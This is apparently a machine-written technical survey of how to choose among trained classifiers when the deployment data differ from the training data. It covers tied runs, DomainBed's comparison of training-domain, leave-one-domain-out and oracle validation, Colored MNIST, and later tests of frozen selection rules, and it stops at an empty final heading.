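# Choosing among training runs with in-distribution versus shifted validation data

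## How a training run is chosen, and what a tie leaves undecided

Model selection is the step at which a developer chooses one trained model from several candidates. Developers usually score every candidate on labelled examples not used in training and keep the one with the best score. This works well when the model will be used on the same kind of data. Choosing is harder when the model has to work in a hospital, on a camera or for a population that supplied none of the training data, because candidates with nearly equal scores on familiar data can behave differently there. The developer then needs to know whether candidates with equal scores really differ on the new data and, if they do, whether any data already on hand can be used to tell which is better.

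### Where the candidates come from

A classifier, such as a neural network that labels chest X-rays, learns from examples that pair an input with its correct label. The standard training method, empirical risk minimization (ERM), adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to minimize the average error on the training examples. For n examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), ERM minimizes (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where f is the prediction function and the loss ℓ measures the error on one example. When the examples come from several places, ERM pools them.

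The same dataset and training procedure can produce many different models, partly because training involves chance. Training starts from random weights, takes the examples in random order and often alters them at random, for instance by flipping an image. A number called the random seed determines all these choices, so changing it produces a different network. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, repeated an earlier experiment in which changing just one bit of the starting weights led to as much disagreement between networks as changing the seed, though the effect depended on how long training lasted.

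The developer adds more variety by trying different hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training starts. One is the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, compared 64 combinations of six hyperparameters on each of 22 image-classification tasks.

A training run is one execution of the training procedure with a given seed and settings. The software saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals, so even a single run produces more than one model. In *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) saved 51 checkpoints in each of 540 runs, one every hundred steps from step 0 to step 5,000, for a total of 27,540. Google's guide to training pipelines advises developers to train for a fixed number of steps, keep the best few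 checkpoints and choose among them afterwards. The last checkpoint is often not the best, because the validation score tends to fluctuate around a level once it has stopped rising.

"Best" here means best on a validation set, which consists of labelled examples that the developer keeps out of training. Zaveri calls a procedure for choosing a candidate from validation measurements a selection rule. The simplest selection rule picks the candidate with the highest validation accuracy.

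### Ties

A domain is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital, one type of camera, or one style of drawing. The training domains supply the training examples, and the target domain is where the chosen model will be used. Held-out data from the same distribution as the training data are called in-distribution, and data from any other distribution are called shifted, or out-of-distribution.

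Many candidates score close together on in-distribution data, so selection requires deciding how small a difference counts as a tie. Two or more runs are tied when their in-distribution scores differ by less than a stated tolerance, and the same definition applies to checkpoints within a run. The tolerance greatly affects how many candidates remain. Liu and colleagues kept every checkpoint whose accuracy on the training domains was within a set margin of the run's best. On average, a margin of 0.1 percentage points left 1.30 checkpoints per run, 0.5 left 3.92, and 1.0 left 9.71. At the 0.5-point margin, more than one checkpoint remained in 391 of the 540 runs.

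In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave the name "underspecified" to training procedures that can return many models with equally good in-distribution performance. If that performance is the only basis for choosing among the models, the choice is arbitrary.

An arbitrary choice of seed hardly matters for data like the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, varying only the seed, and estimated that their accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar photographs would have a standard deviation of 0.034 percentage points. On ImageNet-Sketch, which contains sketches instead of photographs, the same networks had a standard deviation of 0.257 points, more than seven times as large. At that spread, the best and worst of 50 runs will differ by more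 than a point on average. Jordan found no explanation for why the variation appears together with the shift.

Other properties can vary far more than accuracy. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8% in certified robustness across ten seeds. Certified robustness is a proven guarantee that small changes to an input leave the model's answer unchanged. The paper compares this with a 0.1% standard deviation in ImageNet accuracy from an earlier study. The figures come from separate experiments, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that a narrow spread in accuracy implies little about the spread in other properties.

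### Four sources of selection data

If candidates tie on in-distribution scores, the developer can score them on other data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, studied domain generalization, which means training a model on several domains so that it performs well on an unseen one. They argued that choosing a model is itself a learning problem and so requires an assumption about how the target data relate to the training data. They compared three sources of selection data in a testbed named DomainBed.

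Training-domain validation is the default. The developer holds back part of each training domain, pools these parts and chooses the model with the best accuracy on the pool. This method needs no extra training, and it assumes that target examples are distributed similarly to the training examples. A known theoretical bound supports it by limiting a classifier's error on the target to its error on the training domains plus a measure of how far the two distributions diverge. The bound guarantees little when they diverge widely.

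Leave-one-domain-out validation tries to simulate the shift by testing models on domains they weren't trained on. Given d training domains and one choice of hyperparameters, the developer trains d models, each with a different domain left out, tests each on its left-out domain, and averages the d accuracies. The developer then picks the hyperparameters with the best average and trains a final model on all d domains. This method assumes that the training domains and the target are all drawn from one larger population of domains. Benchmarks often have only three training domains, which is a small sample, and Zaveri cautions that the shifts among them may not represent the shift to a new target. The method also scores hyperparameters, not the final model, so it cannot separate two finished runs that differ only in their seed.

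A shifted validation set can help choose between training runs that tie on in-distribution validation data. It contains labelled data from a domain that is neither a training domain nor the target, and the developer uses it only for selection. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, follows this practice, with a validation shift that is "similar to, but distinct from" the one in the test data. In its wildlife task, the training, validation and test photographs come from three separate sets of camera traps. In its satellite task, the training images date from before 2013, the validation images from 2013 to 2015 and the test images from 2016 onwards. The developer assumes that runs which cope better with one change of conditions will also cope better with another. Setting this domain aside for validation means its labels can't be used for training.

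In oracle selection, the developer chooses a run using labelled validation data from the target itself, and so needs no assumption about how the target relates to other data. Because those labels are unavailable in the problem being studied, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept oracle selection as a valid way to benchmark methods. They still report it, but they allow each method only 20 queries, one for each choice of hyperparameters, and use only the final checkpoint of each run. They point out that without some such limit, one could simply train on the target data.

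### Order, not level

Choosing a model with any of these sources requires that the candidates scoring higher on the validation data generally also score higher on the target. The validation score does not have to predict how accurate a model will be on the target, so a shift that lowers every candidate's score by the same amount, however large, leaves the choice unchanged. *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) states this ranking condition explicitly and notes that it can hold even when the target is far more difficult than the validation data. If the shift puts a different model in first place, the condition fails, and a more precise validation score does not restore it.

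They also measured how closely the ranking of models by validation loss matches their ranking by deployment loss. In each repetition, they trained 48 models with different hyperparameters on a biological prediction task and computed the Spearman rank correlation between the two losses, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated. For tasks that predict properties of molecules, the correlation was between 0.44 and 0.77, and it was 0.72 even on a split that the team had built to be mismatched. It was 0.19 for predicting the response of cells to unseen drugs, and 0.01 and −0.10 for two protein tasks.

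The figure was negative in that protein task because every variant in the deployment data was fitter than the fittest variant in the training data, so the models had to extrapolate beyond anything the validation set contained. The models that extrapolated best had about twice the learning rate and four times the width of those that scored best on validation. Using a larger validation set from the same range would have led to the same wrong choice, with more confidence.

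Those 48 candidates differed in their settings, and many were not close to a tie. Ties are the harder case, and a decomposition by Liu and colleagues shows why. Write a candidate's score on the target as

target score = ψ(source score) + ε,

where the source score is its score on the training domains, ψ is some increasing function and ε is a residual, whatever the source score leaves unexplained for that candidate. If candidate i leads candidate j on the training domains, the lead is certain to carry over when the gap between the two ψ terms exceeds the largest difference between any two residuals. In an exact tie the ψ terms cancel. The difference on the target is then εᵢ − εⱼ and nothing else, and the source score contains no information about it.

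In practice, near-ties are much like ties. Among checkpoints within half a point of the best, Liu and colleagues found average rank correlations between source accuracy and target accuracy of −0.045, 0.138 and 0.065 on three image benchmarks. Choosing the top checkpoint from such a group is therefore close to picking at random. Some other measurement on the training domains might do better, but they also proved that no rule that uses only those domains can pick the best model for every possible target.

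A shifted validation set must also meet the condition. *Benchmarking the Domain Gap* (2026) compares models that read images from a swallowed capsule camera, and the models' rankings on two outside datasets agreed only weakly. One model ranked eighth on the data source used for training but second on one of the outside datasets, so a developer who had carried forward only the top few models from the training source would not have tested it on the outside data.

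### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how much the choice among tied runs can affect target accuracy. Ten runs are tied on in-distribution data, and their accuracies on the target have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The developer cannot see these accuracies but can see another score for each run, a proxy that has correlation r with target accuracy.

Suppose that proxy and target accuracy are jointly normal. A run whose proxy score lies z standard deviations above the mean then has an expected target accuracy r × z × 2 points above the mean. The developer picks the run with the highest proxy score, and the highest of ten standard normal draws is on average 1.54 (a University of Washington table gives 1.53875). The expected gain over picking a run at random is therefore

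gain = r × 2 × 1.54 points.

Animal and plant breeders use the same method to predict the result of selecting parents. In University of Washington (2020) lecture notes, the predicted result is intensity times accuracy times spread.

With r = 1, the gain is 3.08 points, the same as with perfect knowledge of the target. With r = 0.5, it is 1.54 points. With r = 0, there is no gain, and choosing by validation score is no better than choosing at random. A negative r would make the choice worse than random. The assumed spread of 2 points is within the range reported in *WILDS*, where the standard deviation between repeated runs on shifted test data ranged from 0.1 points for code completion to 6.4 for tumour detection.

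The calculation so far assumes that the proxy is measured without error. Suppose instead that it is accuracy on a shifted validation set of 500 labelled examples, and that the runs score near 70%. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2.05 points, which is as large as the differences the developer hopes to detect. If the runs' true accuracies on the shifted domain also have a standard deviation of 2 points, the correlation between measured and true accuracy is 2 / √(2² + 2.05²), or about 0.70. If r is now the correlation between true accuracy on the shifted domain and accuracy on the target, the gain falls to about 2.15 × r points, or 2.15 for r = 1, about 1.07 for r = 0.5, and still zero for r = 0.

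This estimate is somewhat too pessimistic, because it treats the errors as independent across runs when all ten runs are tested on the same 500 examples. An unusually hard batch lowers every score together, so the differences between runs contain less noise than the individual scores do. For tasks with two classes, Jordan proved that the noise variance between runs on a shared test set is roughly the error rate divided by twice the number of test examples, provided the runs are calibrated as a group. This means, for example, that among the examples to which 30% of runs give a certain label, about 30% really have it. The variance here is then 0.3/1,000, which gives a standard deviation of 1.73 points instead of 2.05 and raises the gain to about 2.33 × r. This correction is also approximate, because a shift can upset the calibration.

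More labels shrink this loss. With 5,000 examples instead of 500, even the calculation with independent errors gives 2.93 × r. But adding labels from the shifted domain doesn't change r, which depends on how that domain and the target each rank the runs. A developer can measure r only with labels from the target.

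## DomainBed: three selection rules applied to the same models

A developer needs target labels to measure how much accuracy a selection rule loses on the target domain. Researchers can measure this on a benchmark, where every domain has labels and each can serve in turn as the target. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to make these measurements on a large scale. Their July 2020 preprint covered nine training methods and 45,900 networks. The version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2021 covered fourteen methods, seven image datasets and 58,000 trained models.

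Two of the datasets are synthetic variants of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Rotated MNIST rotates the digits by a different angle in each domain, and Colored MNIST colours them. The other five contain real images. PACS has photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes, and OfficeHome and DomainNet also vary in style. VLCS combines photographs from four older collections, and Terra Incognita has pictures of wild animals from camera traps at four locations.

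ERM is one of the fourteen methods, and the other thirteen add something intended to help on unseen domains. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is designed to learn features for which the same linear classifier is optimal in every training domain. CORAL penalizes differences between training domains in the mean and covariance of the network's features.

### One search, three choices

Suppose a dataset has domains A, B, C and D, and D is the target. DomainBed splits each domain at random into a large part (80%) and a small part (20%). For each method, it draws 20 random hyperparameter combinations and trains one model per combination on the large parts of A, B and C.

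Training-domain validation scores these models on the small parts of A, B and C. Leave-one-domain-out validation requires three more models for each combination, leaving out A, B and C in turn. Oracle selection scores the 20 original models on the small part of D. It allows only one look per run, at the final checkpoint, which rules out early stopping (going back to an earlier checkpoint that did better). Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also tried limiting the number of target labels instead of the number of looks, but the results varied too much to be useful.

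Each selected model's reported accuracy comes from the large part of D. Every domain serves as the target in turn, and the whole study ran three times with new hyperparameters, starting weights and data splits. The standard errors therefore include variation from the hyperparameter search, which papers that vary only the seed leave out.

### What each rule cost ERM

The table gives ERM's target accuracy in per cent, averaged over the domains of each dataset.

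| Dataset | Training-domain | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle | Oracle minus training-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 51.5 | 36.7 | 57.8 | +6.3 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 97.7 | 97.8 | −0.2 |
| VLCS | 77.5 | 77.2 | 77.6 | +0.1 |
| PACS | 85.5 | 83.0 | 86.7 | +1.2 |
| OfficeHome | 66.5 | 65.7 | 66.4 | −0.1 |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1 | 41.4 | 53.0 | +6.9 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 40.6 | 41.3 | +0.4 |
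| Average | 66.6 | 63.2 | 68.7 | +2.1 |

For all fourteen methods, the average is highest with oracle selection, second highest with training-domain validation and lowest with leave-one-domain-out validation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz put the advantage of oracle selection for ERM at 2.3 points in their text, but their table gives 2.1.

About 90% of that advantage comes from Colored MNIST and Terra Incognita. On the other five datasets the oracle gained at most 1.2 points, and on two it did slightly worse than training-domain validation, which is possible because the oracle uses only final checkpoints. Where the gap is small, training-domain validation may have ranked the 20 candidates well, or the candidates may have been about equally good on the target. The averages do not show which. The candidates also differed in their settings, so the experiment does not isolate runs that tie on in-distribution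 data.

When the search on PACS was expanded from 20 to 100 hyperparameter combinations, ERM's accuracy rose from 86.7 to 88.0 under oracle selection but went from 85.5 to 85.2 under training-domain validation. This suggests that the larger search produced better models, but that training-domain validation did not help to find them. Accuracy under leave-one-domain-out validation rose from 83.0 to 84.4, still the lowest of the three.

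Terra Incognita matters more for practice than Colored MNIST because nobody designed its shift to defeat a selection rule. The oracle improved ERM's accuracy over training-domain validation at all four camera locations, by 3.2 to 9.6 points. At the location with the largest gain, training-domain validation gave 49.8% with a standard error of 4.4, and the oracle gave 59.4% with a standard error of 0.9, so the results of training-domain validation also varied much more between repetitions there.

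### Why Colored MNIST defeats validation on the training domains

Colored MNIST has two classes, and every digit is red or blue. A digit's shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in every domain. Its colour predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in one domain, 80% in another and 10% in the third, where the relationship is reversed. Colour is therefore a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but not in some other domains.

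Suppose the reversed domain is the target. A classifier that uses colour averages (90 + 80) / 2 = 85% on the two training domains and scores 10% on the target. A classifier that uses shape scores 75% on the training domains and on the target. Training-domain validation therefore selects the colour classifier, which scores 10 points higher on the training domains but 65 points lower on the target.

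A classifier that can use both colour and shape still gets its best in-distribution accuracy by following colour whenever the two point to different labels. In those cases, the odds in the training domains favour colour by (0.85 × 0.25) to (0.15 × 0.75), or about 1.9 to 1.

The experiments match this arithmetic, with accuracies far below the 50% that guessing would give. When the reversed domain was the target and training-domain validation was the selection rule, all fourteen methods in DomainBed scored between 9.8% and 10.5%. *WOODS* (Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of ten time-series datasets, includes three synthetic tasks built on the same plan, and all nine methods tested scored between 9.2% and 10.4%.

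Under oracle selection, ERM reached 28.7% on the reversed domain and IRM reached 58.5%. The two methods scored nearly the same on the other two domains, so IRM's average over all three was 9.9 points higher (67.7% against 57.8%). Under training-domain validation, its lead was only 0.5 points (52.0% against 51.5%). The training procedure was the same in both comparisons. The searches had produced IRM models that relied less on colour, but training-domain validation did not select them.

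*Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* (Hemati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports this trade-off for trained networks. In the original version of the Colored MNIST experiment, ERM scored 86.4% on the training data and 14.0% on the test data, while IRM scored 71.0% and 65.6%. Selecting by accuracy on the training domains would therefore favor ERM by about 15 points, even though its accuracy on the target domain is more than 50 points lower.

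Leave-one-domain-out validation fails on this dataset too, for reasons that depend on the target. When the target is the reversed domain, colour predicts the label in the same way in both training domains, so holding one out doesn't reveal that a model relies on colour, and ERM again scored 10.0%. When the target is one of the other two, the reversed domain is among the training domains. A model that learned to use colour in one training domain then does very badly on the other, worse than the 50% scored by a model that learned nothing. The rule therefore probably favours settings under which training fails, which would explain why ERM scored 50.0% and 50.1% on these targets, against 71.7% and 72.9% under training-domain validation. Later experiments test whether holding out a domain works better when the shifts are less contrived.

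Researchers disagree about how much to blame the training method and how much to blame the selection rule. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) argues that DomainBed may understate many methods because spurious correlations in the validation data mislead the choice among their models. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hold that a method without a way to choose its hyperparameters is incomplete. Both can be right, because IRM can produce a better model for the reversed domain, but a developer with labels only from the training domains cannot recognise it under these rules. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) extended the comparison to medical data and ruled out selection on the test environment as unrealistic.

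### Does no method beat ERM by more than a point?

DomainBed is best known for the negative result that no method in it outperforms ERM by more than one point under the same experimental conditions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz state this in their abstract and, in the body of the paper, extend it to every selection rule.

Their results contradict the second statement. CORAL had the highest average under all three rules. It led ERM by 0.9 points under training-domain validation (67.5 against 66.6) and by 0.5 under the oracle (69.2 against 68.7), but by 1.8 under leave-one-domain-out validation (65.0 against 63.2). No other method led ERM by more than one point under any rule. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also report a separate claim, that no improvement over ERM was statistically significant at the 5% level. With only three repetitions, a difference has to be large to pass that test.

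The averages also hide a more consistent difference on OfficeHome, where CORAL beat ERM by 2.2, 2.8 and 2.0 points under the three rules. Each gap was more than three times its standard error. The result therefore holds for averages over these seven datasets under two of the rules, but it doesn't guarantee that ERM is as good as the alternatives on a given problem.

Changing the selection rule usually moved scores more than changing the method did. ERM's average varies by 5.5 points across the three rules, about three times CORAL's largest lead over ERM. Comparisons between papers that use different rules are therefore unreliable. GroupDRO, which gives more weight to the training domains with the largest errors, trailed ERM under every rule. Yet its oracle average of 67.9 is 1.3 points above ERM's average under training-domain validation. All thirteen alternatives would appear to beat ERM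 if their scores came from oracle selection and ERM's came from training-domain validation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore ask researchers to label oracle results, state how they limited access to the target domain, and never compare those results with baselines tuned without that access.

The DomainBed paper limits its negative result to the setting it tested, because a claim that one method does not outperform another can only be checked in a specified setting. It leaves readers to judge whether that setting is relevant. ERM compared well with earlier published results partly because it used a larger network. Moving from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, a deeper version of the same design, added 3.7 points on average, while data augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes) added 0.5. Many of the competing methods can also behave almost exactly like ERM, because their search ranges include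 settings at which the extra penalty hardly matters. Training-domain validation will tend to choose those settings whenever the penalty lowers in-distribution accuracy, which makes the results of different methods more similar.

### Objections to the oracle, and a compromise

Oracle selection measures what a method could achieve if somebody solved the selection problem. Hemati and colleagues object that it is unfair even for that purpose, because methods with more hyperparameters and training tricks, such as a warm-up period or a running average of the weights, have more settings to tune on the target data.

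The best of 20 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. If the oracle ranks candidates almost perfectly, a method whose 20 candidates have a standard deviation of 3 points on the target gains about 5.6 points over a random pick, while a method with a standard deviation of 1 point gains about 1.9. The first method can therefore score higher even if its typical model is no better. In DomainBed's search, IRM's penalty weight alone ranged over six powers of ten.

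DomainBed's averages give this objection little support, however. When the oracle replaced training-domain validation, the thirteen alternatives gained an average of 2.2 points and ERM gained 2.1. DANN and its variant C-DANN, which train a second network to tell the domains apart, had by far the most settings to tune and gained 1.6 and 2.6 points. Allowing every method the same 20 looks probably helped keep the gains similar. The objection is stronger where researchers set their own number of trials.

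Forbidding early stopping causes a different problem, which *WOODS* (Gagnon-Audet and colleagues) describes. On synthetic data such as Colored MNIST, a network learns the spurious feature early, so selecting for high accuracy on the training domains favors early checkpoints that do badly on the target. Considering only the final checkpoint avoids this. On real data, however, nobody knows in advance how many steps a given setting needs, so Gagnon-Audet and colleagues trained past the point of overfitting, and the final checkpoint therefore represents its run poorly.

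A compromise, called oracle train-domain validation, first selects the checkpoint in each run with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. It then selects the run whose chosen checkpoint has the highest accuracy on target validation data. This still requires target labels, but only one checkpoint per run is evaluated on them.

On five real datasets, covering sleep stages, imagined movements, sign language and physical activity, ERM averaged 66.4% under training-domain validation and 68.3% under the compromise. Spectral decoupling, which penalises large network outputs, averaged 66.2% and 68.8%, so it was slightly behind ERM under the first rule and slightly ahead under the second. Because both rules pick the checkpoint from training-domain data, most of the difference between their results must come from how they choose among runs. IRM stayed well behind ERM under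 both rules, although it had averaged 54.1% against ERM's 23.7% on the three synthetic tasks with oracle selection. That advantage depended on the kind of shift as much as on the selection rule.

### Information that reaches the model before selection

Information about the target can enter an experiment through the hyperparameter search range, even when the target's labels are withheld during model selection. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues point out that a researcher who narrows the range to values already known to work on a test domain has in effect consulted that domain, even if the final choice uses only training data.

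In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) raise the same concern and another about pretraining. Most experiments in DomainBed start from a network already trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, and many target domains consist of similar photographs. To see how much the pretraining contributes, they compared fine-tuning the whole network with training only its last layer, which leaves the pretrained features unchanged. On OfficeHome, training only the last layer gave an average accuracy of 67.9%, against 65.5% for full fine-tuning. On the sketches in PACS, which look nothing like ImageNet's photographs, it gave 45.9%, against 77.1%. When they started from a network pretrained on ImageNet without the labels, full fine-tuning did better on OfficeHome, with 57.3% against 43.4%. High target accuracy can therefore come mostly from pretraining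 rather than from the training domains.

As remedies, Yu and colleagues suggest pretraining without labels or not at all, and testing each trained model on several target domains, since one choice of settings is harder to fit to several targets than to one. On one half of NICO++, a dataset of photographs taken in different surroundings, the advantage of oracle selection over training-domain validation was 1.26 points with a separate choice for each target and 0.72 with a single choice for three. On the other half, it fell from 0.49 to 0.10. They also extend the charge of hidden oracle selection to methods that are presented as needing no group labels but use worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where a model does worst, to choose models.

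Pretraining without labels changed the ranking of the ten methods tested, with all models chosen by training-domain validation. RSC, which mutes the features a network relies on most, rose from seventh place to second. Fishr, which matches the variance of gradients across domains, fell from third to eighth with one pretrained network and to sixth with another. SWAD, which averages the weights over a stretch of training, came first each time and beat ERM by 2.0 to 3.3 points. Even without oracle selection, that is a larger gain than any method achieved in the original DomainBed study.

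Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) studied stronger pretrained models in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* They used a version of CLIP, which was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images and can classify a picture without further training by comparing it with the text of each label. For each test image, they measured the cosine similarity between the pretrained model's representations of the image and its correct label. They discarded images with very low similarity, which were often mislabeled, and images with very high similarity, which often contained the label as text, then split the rest at 0.21.

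This score predicted accuracy well even after fine-tuning. Across five DomainBed datasets, the best method averaged 84.7% on the images that CLIP already matched well and 57.1% on the others, while ERM averaged 71.1% and 47.0%. On the full datasets, CLIP reached 71.5% without fine-tuning, ERM lowered this to 65.5%, and the best method raised it to 78.1%. ERM is a weak baseline when training starts from CLIP, because fine-tuning can destroy useful features. Methods that keep the network close to its pretrained state do much better.

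Teterwak and colleagues used the hyperparameters that each method's developers recommended, so they did not apply a common selection rule, and those recommendations may reflect earlier results on the same datasets. SWAD uses validation loss on the training domains to decide which stretch of training to average, while a similar method starts averaging after a fixed number of steps. On the poorly matched images, the simpler method scored 53.0% and SWAD 51.1%, a difference the team attributes to overfitting to the training domains.

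### Where ERM stands in 2025 and 2026

Recent results no longer support the general claim that no method beats ERM by much. *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) lists ensembles and weight averaging among the methods that outperform it on DomainBed. In that paper's comparison, these two methods combine 18 models from the hyperparameter search by averaging either their predictions or their weights. This avoids having to select a single model but requires training many. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) also describes an updated baseline, ERM++, which keeps ERM's objective but improves the fine-tuning and averages the weights.

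Methods that look for features shared across domains have a more mixed record. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), ERM averaged 83.8% on PACS, CORAL 83.5%, IRM 81.1% and Fishr 85.5%. DomainBed reported the same 85.5% for plain ERM in 2021, so differences between implementations can be as large as a method's lead. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports that its new method had the best average on three DomainBed datasets with the pretrained network frozen. When the whole network was fine-tuned and photographs from PACS were the target, the method scored 95.0% and ERM 95.1%.

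The closest recent counterpart to DomainBed covers models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on six datasets and chose among them by training-domain validation. For each method, they tried the default settings and ten random combinations, then retrained the best of these with two more seeds. They conclude that specialised methods improve only marginally on ERM and that none is consistently best.

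In their results, the specialised methods do better than this conclusion suggests. MOOSA, which adds side tasks such as predicting one type of input from another, had higher mean accuracy than ERM in all ten of their comparisons that used several training domains. Its lead ranged from 1.0 point on sentiment analysis to 8.3 points on diagnosing motor faults. Singling out MOOSA after seeing the target results is a mild form of oracle selection, but luck is unlikely to explain a lead in all ten comparisons. The warning about consistency holds for other methods. MBCD, which also trains the network to cope when one type of input is missing, was among the best at recognising actions in kitchen videos but came last on motor faults, below ERM.

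Published scores still come from different selection rules. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports its DomainBed results under oracle selection, while *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) uses training-domain validation. Both papers include Terra Incognita, where changing only the selection rule from training-domain validation to oracle selection raised ERM's score by 6.9 points in the original study.

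## Holding out a whole training domain for validation

A developer who needs a model for an unfamiliar domain could test the candidates on a domain they weren't trained on. Leave-one-domain-out validation does this by holding out training domains, but in DomainBed it gave lower average accuracy than training-domain validation for all fourteen methods. More than half of the gap for ERM came from Colored MNIST, whose shift is artificial, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried only 20 hyperparameter settings per method. A better selection formula or a more thorough search might still make this approach work.

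Zaveri tested this in two studies, which appeared together in November 2026, and separated the design of a selection rule from its evaluation. A rule that chooses a model without any target data can still depend on such data if a researcher tried several formulas and kept the one that did best on the target. Yu and colleagues warned of the same leak in hyperparameter ranges. Researchers can avoid it by developing a rule on some datasets, freezing it, and testing it on others.

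### Rewarding the average and the worst domain

The first study used PACS and a collection of 8,000 positive and negative product reviews, whose four domains are books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen products. With one domain as the target, three remain for training, so leave-one-domain-out validation gives three accuracies for each setting. Each setting's score was half the average of these accuracies plus half the lowest, which penalises a setting that fails badly on one domain. Zaveri ran ten searches per target, each covering 100 settings. Accuracy here is balanced accuracy, which is the share of examples the model gets right in each class, averaged over classes.

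Choosing runs by this score instead of by training-domain validation changed target accuracy by −0.121 percentage points on PACS (95% interval −1.025 to +0.828) and by −0.344 points on the reviews (−0.651 to −0.045). On PACS it did better in five repetitions and worse in five, so it may help or harm. On the reviews it did worse in nine of ten, which is fairly good evidence of a small loss. The score's emphasis on the lowest accuracy did not improve accuracy on the worst target either. On the reviews, that accuracy averaged 79.85% under both rules.

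A weak search does not explain these results. The main search method, particle swarm optimization, moves a group of candidate settings towards the best ones found so far. It reached higher leave-one-domain-out scores than random search on both datasets, but the settings it found with leave-one-domain-out validation were still no better on the target than those from training-domain validation.

In response to the target results, Zaveri cut the weight on the lowest accuracy from a half to a quarter. The difference became +0.310 points on PACS, with an interval that still included zero, and −0.408 on the reviews. Even a clear gain would have needed a fresh test, because the target results had influenced the choice of weight.

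### A rule frozen before its test

The second study gave every selection rule the same pool of 64 settings for each target, so a lucky search could not favour one rule. On VLCS and OfficeHome, which supply eight targets, Zaveri measured the target accuracy of all 64 settings and used the results to design one rule with two steps:

1. Score the 64 settings by training-domain validation and keep the best 16.
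2. Among those 16, choose the setting with the highest leave-one-domain-out mean minus standard deviation.

For a setting c and m training domains, the score in the second step is

R(c) = mean(A₁, …, Aₘ) − SD(A₁, …, Aₘ),

where Aₑ is the accuracy on held-out domain e. The rule averages R over three training seeds. To take invented numbers, a setting with accuracies of 80, 70 and 60% has a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 8.2, so it scores 61.8. A setting with 72, 68 and 67% has a lower mean, 69, but a standard deviation of only 2.2, and it wins with 66.8. The shortlist is there because a setting that did equally badly everywhere would incur no penalty for variation.

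Zaveri fixed the rule before training any model on the two test datasets, Terra Incognita and SVIRO. Terra Incognita has four domains, each a camera location. SVIRO contains synthetic images of car interiors and has ten domains, each a car model. For each of these 14 target domains, Zaveri retrained models on all the training domains, using five seeds for the settings chosen by the fixed rule and five for those chosen by training-domain validation.

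### The result on fourteen targets

The frozen rule beat training-domain validation by 0.444 points on Terra Incognita but trailed it by 0.251 on SVIRO. The average difference is +0.097 points when the two datasets count equally (95% interval from −0.685 to +0.960) and −0.05 when all 14 targets count equally, so its sign depends on the weighting. The frozen rule did better on five targets and worse on nine.

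Single targets had a large influence on the overall estimate. The biggest gain was 2.725 points at one camera location, where accuracy rose from 20.4% to 23.2% and the rule won with all five seeds. The biggest loss was 4.272 points on the car model X5, where accuracy fell from 93.7% to 89.4% and the rule lost with four of the five seeds. The overall estimate would be about +0.32 without that car and about −0.28 without that camera location.

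On 11 of the 14 targets, the frozen rule's choice did better with some seeds and worse with others. Zaveri found that the accuracy of one setting on one target had a median standard deviation across seeds of 2.253 points on Terra Incognita and 1.166 on SVIRO. If seeds affect the two chosen settings independently, the difference between two five-seed averages has a standard error of roughly 1.4 points on Terra Incognita and 0.7 on SVIRO. Ten of the 14 effects are smaller than the standard error for their dataset.

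None of this shows that the two rules are equivalent. To show equivalence, a researcher has to state in advance the largest difference that would be unimportant, then obtain an interval wholly within that margin. Zaveri set no margin, and the interval extends almost a full point in the new rule's favour. A one-point gain would be large here, because on the eight development targets the setting chosen by training-domain validation was on average only 0.943 points below the best of the 64.

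The result covers one formula, two datasets, one partly frozen pretrained network and short training runs of 200 updates, so it also does not show that leave-one-domain-out validation fails in general. The interval reflects variation among these 14 targets, which share training domains, and gives little information about other datasets.

In this test, a higher leave-one-domain-out score was poor evidence of a better model. On all 14 targets, the frozen rule found a setting with a higher score than the one training-domain validation had chosen, but only five of those settings did better on the target.

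### Held-out domains as a tie-breaker

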